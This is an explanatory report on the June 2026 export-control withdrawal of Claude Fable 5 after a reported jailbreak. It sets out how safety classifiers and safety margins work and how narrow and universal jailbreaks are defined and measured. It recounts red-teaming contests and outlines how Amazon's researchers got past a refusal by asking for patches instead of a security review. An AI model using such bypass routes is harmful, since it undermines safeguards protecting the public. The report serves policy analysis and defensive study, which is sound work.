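# Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies recalling a commercial AI model

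## What is a jailbreak, and why was Claude Fable 5 taken offline?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its developer's safeguards. On 12 June 2026, after a report of a jailbreak, the US Commerce Department barred the AI company Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic then switched both models off for all customers worldwide. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had been out for three days. It returned on 1 July, after the department lifted the restriction and Anthropic added a new safeguard. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls (legal restrictions on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals) to halt a commercial AI model already in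 wide public use.

### Safeguards and the ways around them

Much of what a capable AI model can do is dual use, meaning that the same skill helps both defenders and attackers. A programmer repairing software and an intruder trying to break into it both need to find its flaws, so they may send the model nearly the same request. Removing the skill would probably make the model worse at ordinary programming too, so developers keep it and add safeguards. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, limit who may use the strongest versions, and review past use for patterns of abuse.

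They also run safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check the user's request and the model's answer and block the exchange if either looks dangerous. Every classifier makes mistakes, so the developer has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and letting more harmful ones through. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it set the classifiers for Fable 5 to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this band of deliberately blocked requests a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. As a result, a programmer with an innocent question about a bug is sometimes blocked. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), put the share of sessions that trigger the safeguards at less than 5% on average.

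Someone who jailbreaks a model has found a way of asking that gets an answer these measures should have stopped. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* describes the technique as manipulating a model into bypassing its own safeguards and filters, and some officials and companies call it a bypass. The person needs only ordinary access to the model and doesn't steal anything or alter the model. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak uses a single technique to unblock a wide range of harmful behaviours, at least within one domain such as cybersecurity.

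### Why a developer can switch a model off

The model and its classifiers run in a data centre, not on the user's computer. When someone types a question to Claude, the text travels there over the internet, the classifiers and the model process it, and the answer travels back. Businesses mostly connect through an API, a software interface that lets one program communicate with another. In either case, the customer never has a copy of the model.

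A car maker that discovers a faulty brake has to trace the owners and wait for them to bring the cars in. A dangerous toaster goes on working in somebody's kitchen until the owner hears the news and unplugs it. Anthropic needed less than five hours on 12 June to go from receiving the government's order to shutting out every user of Fable 5. Repairs work in the same central way: the company can replace a classifier on its own servers, and the next request from any user meets the new version. (Open-weight models are an exception. Their developers publish the model's files for anyone to download, and nobody can call those copies back.)

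An operator with central control of a model can cut off all accounts at once, but it can cut off a particular group only if it can identify that group from what it knows about its customers. Anthropic did not reliably know its customers' nationalities, so a restriction on some users became a shutdown for all of them.

### One model under two names

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which is the reason Anthropic gave for using two names.

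In April Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new tier of models above its Opus class, and judged it too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, and about 40 more US software companies that joined later. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer the same level of capability to everybody once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse. By June it considered them strong enough. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) notes that access went from a handful of organisations to the general public in less than three months.

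Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers covering three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is the large-scale harvesting of a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. It also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber ones still in place. For both models, Anthropic began keeping all customer traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days so that its staff could study attacks spread over many requests.

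According to Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no hand-over to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. The public was therefore effectively using the restricted model for nearly everything outside the areas guarded by the classifiers. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could cause more alarm than one of a weaker model because, in the worst case, it would give any user the hacking skills that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. The main factual question in the dispute is whether the reported jailbreak gave users anything close to those skills.

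### From 9 June to 1 July 2026

A person close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned launch date several times and had met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic went further and claimed that the government had explicitly approved the launch. Administration officials complained in the same article that the company had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. The order, which President Trump issued on 2 June, a week before the launch, set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government over new frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

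Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors with at least $13 billion in the company, reported the finding to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. According to Herrera and Nolan, they urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. It is uncertain how much these calls influenced the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's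 own evaluation of the risks.

Accounts differ on what happened on Friday 12 June before the order. An official told Axios that the administration had talked with Anthropic for hours, starting early that day, to try to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that a caller at 1 pm Eastern time demanded that the company take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", which the caller did not explain. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote over the weekend that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

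At 5:21 pm Eastern that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placing both models under export controls. Users had lost access to them by about 10 pm.

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington over the weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan reported that the two sides had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) covers a second letter, which Lutnick sent on 26 June. In it, he dropped the licence requirement for providing Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could name the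 organisations that would use it.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Frenkel and Swanson, who reported on the letter for the New York Times, write that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks in the models and address them, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained restricted, and Anthropic kept consulting the government about which further partners should have it.

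Reports disagree on how long the outage lasted, mainly because they count to different events. American Companies' *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic Claude* gives 18 days offline, but that is how long the export controls lasted, from 12 June to 30 June. Fable 5 users regained access a day later, after 19 calendar days. The exact time was slightly shorter, since access ended late in the evening and 9to5Mac recorded its return by the afternoon of 1 July. The two weeks in the headline of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, is too short for Fable 5 but matches the 14 days until the listed organisations received clearance for Mythos 5.

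### What the order demanded and what it caused

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick did not order Anthropic to shut anything down, and the letter placed no restriction on US citizens using the models inside the United States. It explained how to apply for a licence and said breaches would bring criminal and civil penalties.

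The order reached so widely because of a concept in export law called the deemed export. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. If the order had covered only users abroad, Anthropic could have used a rough but workable filter, such as location or billing address. Under the deemed-export rule, it had to know each user's nationality, wherever that user was. The rule also applied to its own foreign staff, many of whom needed the models for their work. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and could comply only by cutting off everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also describes Anthropic disabling the models in response to a licence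 requirement imposed by the government.

The distinction matters for judging who did what, but only up to a point. Both Sacks and the source at Anthropic say officials asked the company to withdraw the model earlier the same day. When persuasion failed, the administration used a legal instrument that formally required less but led to the model's withdrawal by 10 pm. Anthropic's explanation accounts for the first evening better than for the third week, because a company with time to prepare can ask paying customers for proof of identity.

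The government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security noted at the time, though copies reached the press. Anthropic complained that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that he named the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. These accounts can both be true if Lutnick named the risk without giving evidence for it.

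Anthropic called the model's removal a recall in its statement of 12 June, which objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow potential jailbreak. In product-safety law, a recall usually obliges a manufacturer to warn owners of a defective product and offer them a repair, a replacement or a refund. Lutnick used no such law, and customers had nothing to return. The term fits in a looser sense, because a product already in use left the market over an alleged defect and returned after its maker had changed it. "Withdrawal" is more neutral, since it covers both a temporary suspension like this one and a permanent end to access.

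### The disagreement

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was narrow and minor, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It says that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that withdrew models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a statute sets out a fair, transparent procedure based on technical facts. Officials reply that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous cyber capabilities, and that the company dismissed the warning when it could have fixed the fault or paused access. They describe the export controls as a last resort. Deciding between these positions depends on how much the jailbreak unblocked and what an attacker would have gained from it beyond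 the tools already available. The number of people who lose a service also matters, though it is not obvious in which direction, and a rule that justifies recalling Fable 5 may justify recalling every other frontier model. The decision also depends on which authority may order a withdrawal, on what evidence, and whether a quick fix or a narrower restriction would have dealt with the danger while Fable 5 stayed online.

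## What separates a narrow jailbreak from a universal one?

When Anthropic objected to the June order, it called the reported finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Both adjectives describe how many different harmful requests one technique gets the model to answer, but "non-universal" is a much weaker claim than "narrow". A technique that unlocked half of a model's dangerous hacking skills would not be universal by some definitions, but hardly anyone would call it narrow.

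### Three definitions

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers but obtains only help that the company had blocked as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains some specific harmful behaviour, and Anthropic typically rates it low to moderate in severity because its narrowness limits the attacker. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, though Anthropic doesn't specify how much of the class a jailbreak must unblock to count as universal. As of 30 June, it had classified every reported Fable 5 jailbreak as minor.

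CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank analysis from the weeks when Fable 5 was offline, classifies jailbreaks by how many different requests they work on. A jailbreak is universal if an attacker can add the same text to many different requests, even in unrelated domains, and get prohibited answers, and non-universal if the text works for only one or a few. CNAS's example of a universal jailbreak dates from the first months of ChatGPT, when a single piece of added text got answers about cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and prohibited sexual content.

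FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers assembled 72 requests for each of five domains, including cybersecurity, so a technique must succeed on at least 54 requests in a domain. To save money, they first tried each technique on 8 requests per domain. If it unlocked at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again unlocked at least half, they ran the full set. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, compares a universal jailbreak to a reusable key.

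The number is less exact than it looks. An automated grader marks each answer as a success or a failure, and when FAR.AI's staff compared its results with their own, they found that it had missed about 11% of the real successes in the cyber domain. At that rate, a technique that worked on 80% of cyber requests would score about 71% and fail.

Some people also call a technique "universal" if it works on models from many companies. Timm and colleagues treat this separately, as transferability. A technique could get the same single forbidden answer out of every model on the market and still be narrow in the sense used in the Fable 5 dispute.

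The three definitions agree about extreme cases but differ on intermediate ones. Suppose a technique works on half of the cyber requests and on nothing outside cybersecurity. It would probably be universal under CNAS's wording but not under FAR.AI's threshold, and Anthropic's scheme would place it somewhere between narrow harmful and universal. A company and an official could each cite a published definition and still describe the finding in opposite terms.

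### The safety margin

A real jailbreak can still obtain nothing dangerous, because Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block a lot of harmless work. After the model's return, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that it trains the classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Building ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
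| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other available models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging a program | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Suppose a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100 (the numbers here are invented). Most harmful requests score above 60, but a few score as low as 40. Blocking only requests that score 60 or more would miss those few, so Anthropic sets the threshold at 35. The system then also blocks requests that score between 35 and 60, most of which are innocent, such as a programmer asking for help finding a common flaw. This range is the safety margin, and lowering the threshold widens it.

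If someone finds a way of asking that lowers the score by 15 points, a harmless request at 45 drops to 30 and the model answers it. A request for ransomware drops from 90 to 75 and stays blocked. The safeguard has failed, but the user has gained only help that Anthropic would have been willing to give if its classifier could tell harmless requests from harmful ones. A technique that lowered every score by 60 points would unblock nearly all requests and would be universal.

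Real jailbreak techniques don't lower all scores evenly, so testers can't judge how dangerous a technique is from one unblocked answer. They also have to try it on more harmful requests.

Finding software flaws also falls into two of Anthropic's categories. Anthropic considers it low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaw and high-risk if they couldn't. A classifier can't determine from a request to check code which kind of flaw will turn up, and a flaw can move from high-risk to low-risk as other models improve. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk regardless of what other models can do, and in one case Amazon's researchers obtained code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic still calls the jailbreak minor, arguing that the work was routine defence and that weaker models could produce the same code. Its label therefore depends on what other tools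 can do as well as on the kind of request.

Anthropic also decides how wide the margin should be. Its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that, after later changes, the biology classifier blocks many fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. Fable 5 therefore now gives some answers in ordinary use that would have taken a jailbreak in June. At this end of the scale, people can also dispute what counts as a jailbreak. When an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

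### Twenty requests

A hypothetical test shows the difference between how much a jailbreak technique unlocks and how much harm it could do. A tester writes 20 harmful cyber requests, five in each of four categories, and tries three techniques on them.

| Technique | Exploit writing | Ransomware | Data theft | Knocking websites offline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 20 (5%) |
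| B | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| C | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 17 of 20 (85%) |

Only C meets the three-quarters criterion, which requires 15 of 20. But suppose C's answers on ransomware, data theft and websites contain little that a criminal couldn't get from a weaker model, and its two exploits work only on old software that most people have already updated. Suppose B, meanwhile, lets the model reliably write exploits for current software, which otherwise takes a top expert. B would then be the more serious jailbreak, even though it has less than a third of C's breadth. Even A could be worse than C if its one answer revealed an unknown, critical flaw in software that runs almost everywhere.

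A jailbreak's breadth and its danger are therefore separate measures, as people who work on jailbreak severity mostly accept. Anthropic's draft severity scale scores them on separate axes and lets assessors raise the rating for a single output that is dangerous enough, however narrow the technique. CNAS also proposes judging universality separately from the danger of what a jailbreak unlocks. FAR.AI's percentage measures only breadth, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly assess whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker.

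A jailbreak can make a model's answers much less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under two jailbreaks. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Developers can't rely on that loss, though. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

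### From weapons questions to software flaws

Anthropic's definition comes from work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that reliably bypasses safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and extracts detailed, specific harmful information. The definition was written with a novice in mind who is trying to carry out a long scientific process, needs help at nearly every step and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

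The researchers illustrated this with a simple model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. A technique that unlocks one step is therefore of almost no use to this attacker.

The argument applies only partly to cybersecurity. An experienced intruder may know how to do everything except find a way in, and so need only one answer. Exploits are also easier to check than recipes for a toxin, since the attacker can run the code on a test machine. A jailbreak's narrowness is therefore less reassuring for hacking than for biological weapons, at least when the attacker is skilled.

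To test their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues recruited participants through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten weapons questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Of the 113 reports they submitted, nine had answers to more than six questions and none had answers to all ten, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The prototype held up well against these attacks, but it was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's own chat service.

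The test also used a stricter definition of "universal" than the paper. A technique that got answers to nine out of ten questions would cover the vast majority of them but still not count. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was disappointed by the all-or-nothing goal and argued that a jailbreak covering only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps in the protection.

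In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week in a test with eight questions. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of effort. The system held for five days. On 9 February, according to The Decoder, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed all eight levels but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. By 13 February the company had confirmed one.

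Four entrants cleared every level. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic judged borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two passed with several individual jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The contest was easier than attacking a model in normal service. An automatic grader immediately told entrants whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have repaired them.

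Anthropic has since made the classifiers harder to beat and much less obtrusive. Cunningham and colleagues report that further testing of the older design produced four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all the target questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each. The researchers then built a new version that examines each answer together with the request that prompted it. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system, and in a month's trial on real traffic it marked only 0.05% of requests to be refused.

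Testers found one technique that got that system to answer at least six of the eight questions, or at least 75%. By FAR.AI's threshold, the number of universal jailbreaks could have been one instead of zero, although the two groups used different questions and graded the answers differently.

### Who writes the test, and how hard people look

The percentage depends heavily on which requests the tester chooses. In the 20-request example, technique B unlocks every request to write an exploit and nothing else. If the tester had written 15 exploit requests and 5 others, B would have scored 75% and qualified as universal without any change in what it could do. The choice of questions can affect real tests in the same way. In the 2025 study by Sharma and colleagues, only four reports adequately answered the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 adequately answered the easiest. Sharma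 and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

FAR.AI had an AI model generate most of its requests, and outside experts reviewed the more technical half. For that half, Timm and colleagues looked for requests with little or no legitimate use. This makes scoring clearer, because a success is plainly harmful, but it also leaves out much of the dual-use work at the centre of the Fable 5 dispute. FAR.AI's test might not detect a technique that only got a model to look for ordinary software flaws.

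A jailbreak can also look narrow because its discoverer stopped testing early. If someone reports one unblocked behaviour, the technique may have failed on everything else, or nobody may have tried it on anything else. Citing the technical document that Anthropic published with Fable 5, CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with the model within hours, and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model carries out many steps. The extension covered longer tasks rather than more subjects, but it shows how quickly skilled people can build on a limited result.

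A tester's expertise also affects how broadly a jailbreak works. On the two models that yielded universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests, 500 combinations of known techniques chosen by an experienced tester produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as 1,000 random combinations. The expert's combinations were also more likely to work in three or more domains. Still, a narrow jailbreak may never become universal, because each extension takes work and the developer may block the original technique first.

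A report that no universal jailbreak was found means little without knowing who searched, for how long and by what methods. Participants in a paid programme found no universal jailbreak for one of the intermediate systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, but experts outside the programme then found several, using automated tools and considerable effort. According to CNAS, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, while FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations on the same model around the end of June and found none. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards in between, but FAR.AI had also excluded methods that adapt to a model's responses, which can be the most effective against well-guarded systems.

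On 30 June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and that expert researchers were still looking. FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July, after it returned to service, and found none either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that an attacker using the same tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists, and warns that the result is "not a certificate of safety". For Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That claim is about severity, so it leaves open whether the model has broad jailbreaks that are less severe.

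## What did the reported jailbreak add to what attackers could already do?

Going by the public evidence, the jailbreak Amazon reported gave attackers little or nothing new. Anthropic says older and weaker models could find the same software flaws and write the same exploit code. But most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and it covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. The same technique might have obtained more from Fable 5 on harder tasks.

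### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Amazon does not appear to have published its report. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. It is also unclear why Amazon ran the tests. According to Fortune (2026), an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, but Amazon may have run the tests on its own initiative.

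The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source programs with flaws already listed in the public CVE catalogue, as well as new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems, but the researchers got it to write patches to fix it. They then turned its output by hand, in several steps, into scripts for testing the patches.

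A model has to find a flaw before correcting it. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that an attacker could therefore use the same process to look for weaknesses.

Anthropic describes the last step differently, saying that in one case the model itself produced a proof of concept, which is code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that several people familiar with Amazon's concerns said these centred on the proof of concept. The two accounts of the last step may describe the same code, since a script that tests a patch usually works by trying to trigger the flaw. Neither makes clear how much of the expert work the model did and how much the researchers did. The more the researchers did, the less the jailbreak would have helped someone without their skills.

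An attack also usually takes more than a proof of concept. Modern systems have several layers of protection, so an intruder often has to combine several flaws into an exploit chain. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find individual flaws and write individual proofs of concept. He said they did not claim to have made it search a huge code base such as the Linux kernel for hours and then write a full working chain, which he considers Mythos's real strength. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both practice ranges that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.

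### Capability gain

Capability gain, or uplift, is the difference between what an attacker can do with a jailbreak and what the same attacker could do without it. To estimate it, an assessor has to examine the other available tools as well as the jailbroken model.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when (Anthropic assumes) no other tool could, the gain would have been large. The same result today would add nothing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

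For Fable 5, the most direct comparison is with Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when a classifier blocks a request. If Opus 4.8 can find the flaw and doesn't refuse, the user gets the answer even without the jailbreak, which only changes which model supplies it. Stamos says Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 do this kind of work without refusing.

Officials argued that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That argument compares whole models, whereas capability gain is what a particular jailbreak adds to what attackers could already do. Officials could be right that the model underneath Fable 5 is more dangerous than its rivals, and Anthropic could also be right that this jailbreak gave attackers none of the capabilities that make it more dangerous.

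The gain from a jailbreak also shrinks as other models improve. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. But a few months' lead could still be valuable to an attacker if defenders had not yet fixed the flaws.

### Anthropic's test on other models

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison it published on 30 June. It reports that many less capable models could find the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic also tried eight models on the one exploit demonstration, and all of them produced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

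If the test was fair, it is strong evidence that the jailbreak added little, because nobody needs to jailbreak Fable 5 to get code that Haiku 4.5 will write. But Anthropic was testing a claim about its own product during a dispute with the government, and its account doesn't include the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates.

Without success rates, saying that two models "could" find a flaw may hide a large difference in how often they find it. Suppose Fable 5 finds a certain flaw in nine attempts out of ten and a weaker model finds it in one out of ten (the numbers are invented). After 20 attempts, the weaker model has an 88% chance of having found it at least once, so a tester could truthfully say that both models can find it. The extra attempts might not matter to an attacker who can check each answer automatically, but one who has to sort the real flaw from hundreds of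 false alarms would get much more help from Fable 5. Anthropic accounts for this sorting in its draft severity scale, which lowers a technique's capability gain if an expert has to pick out the outputs that work.

The instructions also affect how hard the test is. A tester who knows where a flaw is can give the model only the faulty file or hint at what is wrong with it, which makes the flaw easier to identify than if the model had to find it unprompted in a large program. Anthropic doesn't say whether the other models received the same code and instructions as Fable 5.

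Some of the models may also have remembered the flaws instead of finding them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the vulnerabilities the company had seen demonstrated as few, minor and previously known. Descriptions and patches for known flaws are often public, so they may be in a model's training data. That would make the success of both the weaker models and Fable 5 less impressive. The models could not have remembered the planted flaws that Moussouris describes, because the code was new, although people who plant flaws may choose familiar kinds.

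Anthropic says that all eight models tested produced the exploit demonstration, but it names only three that found the vulnerabilities. The other five may have missed some of them.

Despite these gaps, Anthropic's account of the reported outputs is probably broadly right. Anthropic named competitors' products and made specific claims about a report that Amazon and the government had also examined, so both could contradict it. Moussouris, who had read the report, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents.

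### What the technique might do on harder tasks

Every model tested completed the exploit demonstration, so it was too easy to show how Fable 5's abilities differ from Haiku 4.5's. Anthropic's results support the claim that the reported outputs gave attackers nothing new, but they don't establish the limit of what attackers could obtain with the technique.

This limit matters because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

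A better test would use difficult, undisclosed flaws. Testers would give the same code and the same number of attempts to other public models, to Fable 5 with the jailbreak, and to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. Suppose that, of 50 flaws, the best other public model finds 5 and Mythos 5 finds 30. If the jailbroken Fable 5 finds 6, the technique has added almost nothing. If it finds 28, an attacker has gained most of the ability that Anthropic reserved for vetted defenders. CNAS recommends a similar approach, in which the government would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry.

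There are some reasons to expect a low score. Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody can give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask it for all the security bugs. A search on that scale also takes many hours and a lot of money (he mentioned a company that spent about a million dollars running Mythos over its own code). Fable 5's classifiers could stop such a long run at many points, and Anthropic's staff might notice it.

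On the other hand, the technique was simple, which makes it easier for other people to discover and use. Anthropic's officials offered its simplicity as reassurance in their talks with the administration, but that simplicity would make the problem worse if the technique did work on harder tasks.

### What the outside experts had seen

Moussouris wrote in mid-June that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. Anthropic chose her, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She has long experience in the field and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. An official's objection that she was a "radical Democrat" has no bearing on her technical account.

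She goes further than Anthropic by arguing that the behaviour was not a bypass, because defenders need a model to find, fix and test flaws in this way. But Fable 5 had refused the direct request for a security review, so the researchers did get past a refusal. Her argument also doesn't show that attackers gain nothing from the same help. The comparison with other models is better evidence on that point.

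Stamos told Hendrix that "we have no evidence" of Fable 5 doing anything for Amazon that the Opus models can't do. He had spoken with the technical staff involved, but neither Axios nor Hendrix reports that he had read the paper. If he was relying on other people's descriptions of it, his statement is weaker than a finding that the paper contains no such evidence.

Stamos also organised an open letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, which had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June. SC Media reports that the signers called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi 2.7 could do what had alarmed the government.

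Many of the signers work in security and know from experience what other models do. But Moussouris says her colleagues had not yet read the paper, so the signers were less able to judge the jailbreak, and more signatures added little evidence about what the paper contained. The signers also had an interest in the outcome, because they wanted the model back for their own work.

Anthropic's defenders were playing down the difference between Mythos 5 and other models while the company was telling the public that Mythos 5 surpassed them all at this work. Stamos acknowledged that Anthropic had partly created its own situation by presenting Mythos as spectacularly better than its rivals.

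Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic would have taken a considerable risk by misreporting this on the day the department lifted its controls. But the statement is about the safeguards as a whole, which can be strong and still have one serious gap, so we can't infer from it what CAISI thought an attacker would have gained from the reported technique.

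CAISI's own findings may not be public. Officials reportedly told it in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

### The cyberweapon argument

White House adviser David Sacks rejected Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor. In a post on X on 13 June, he wrote that it got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon.

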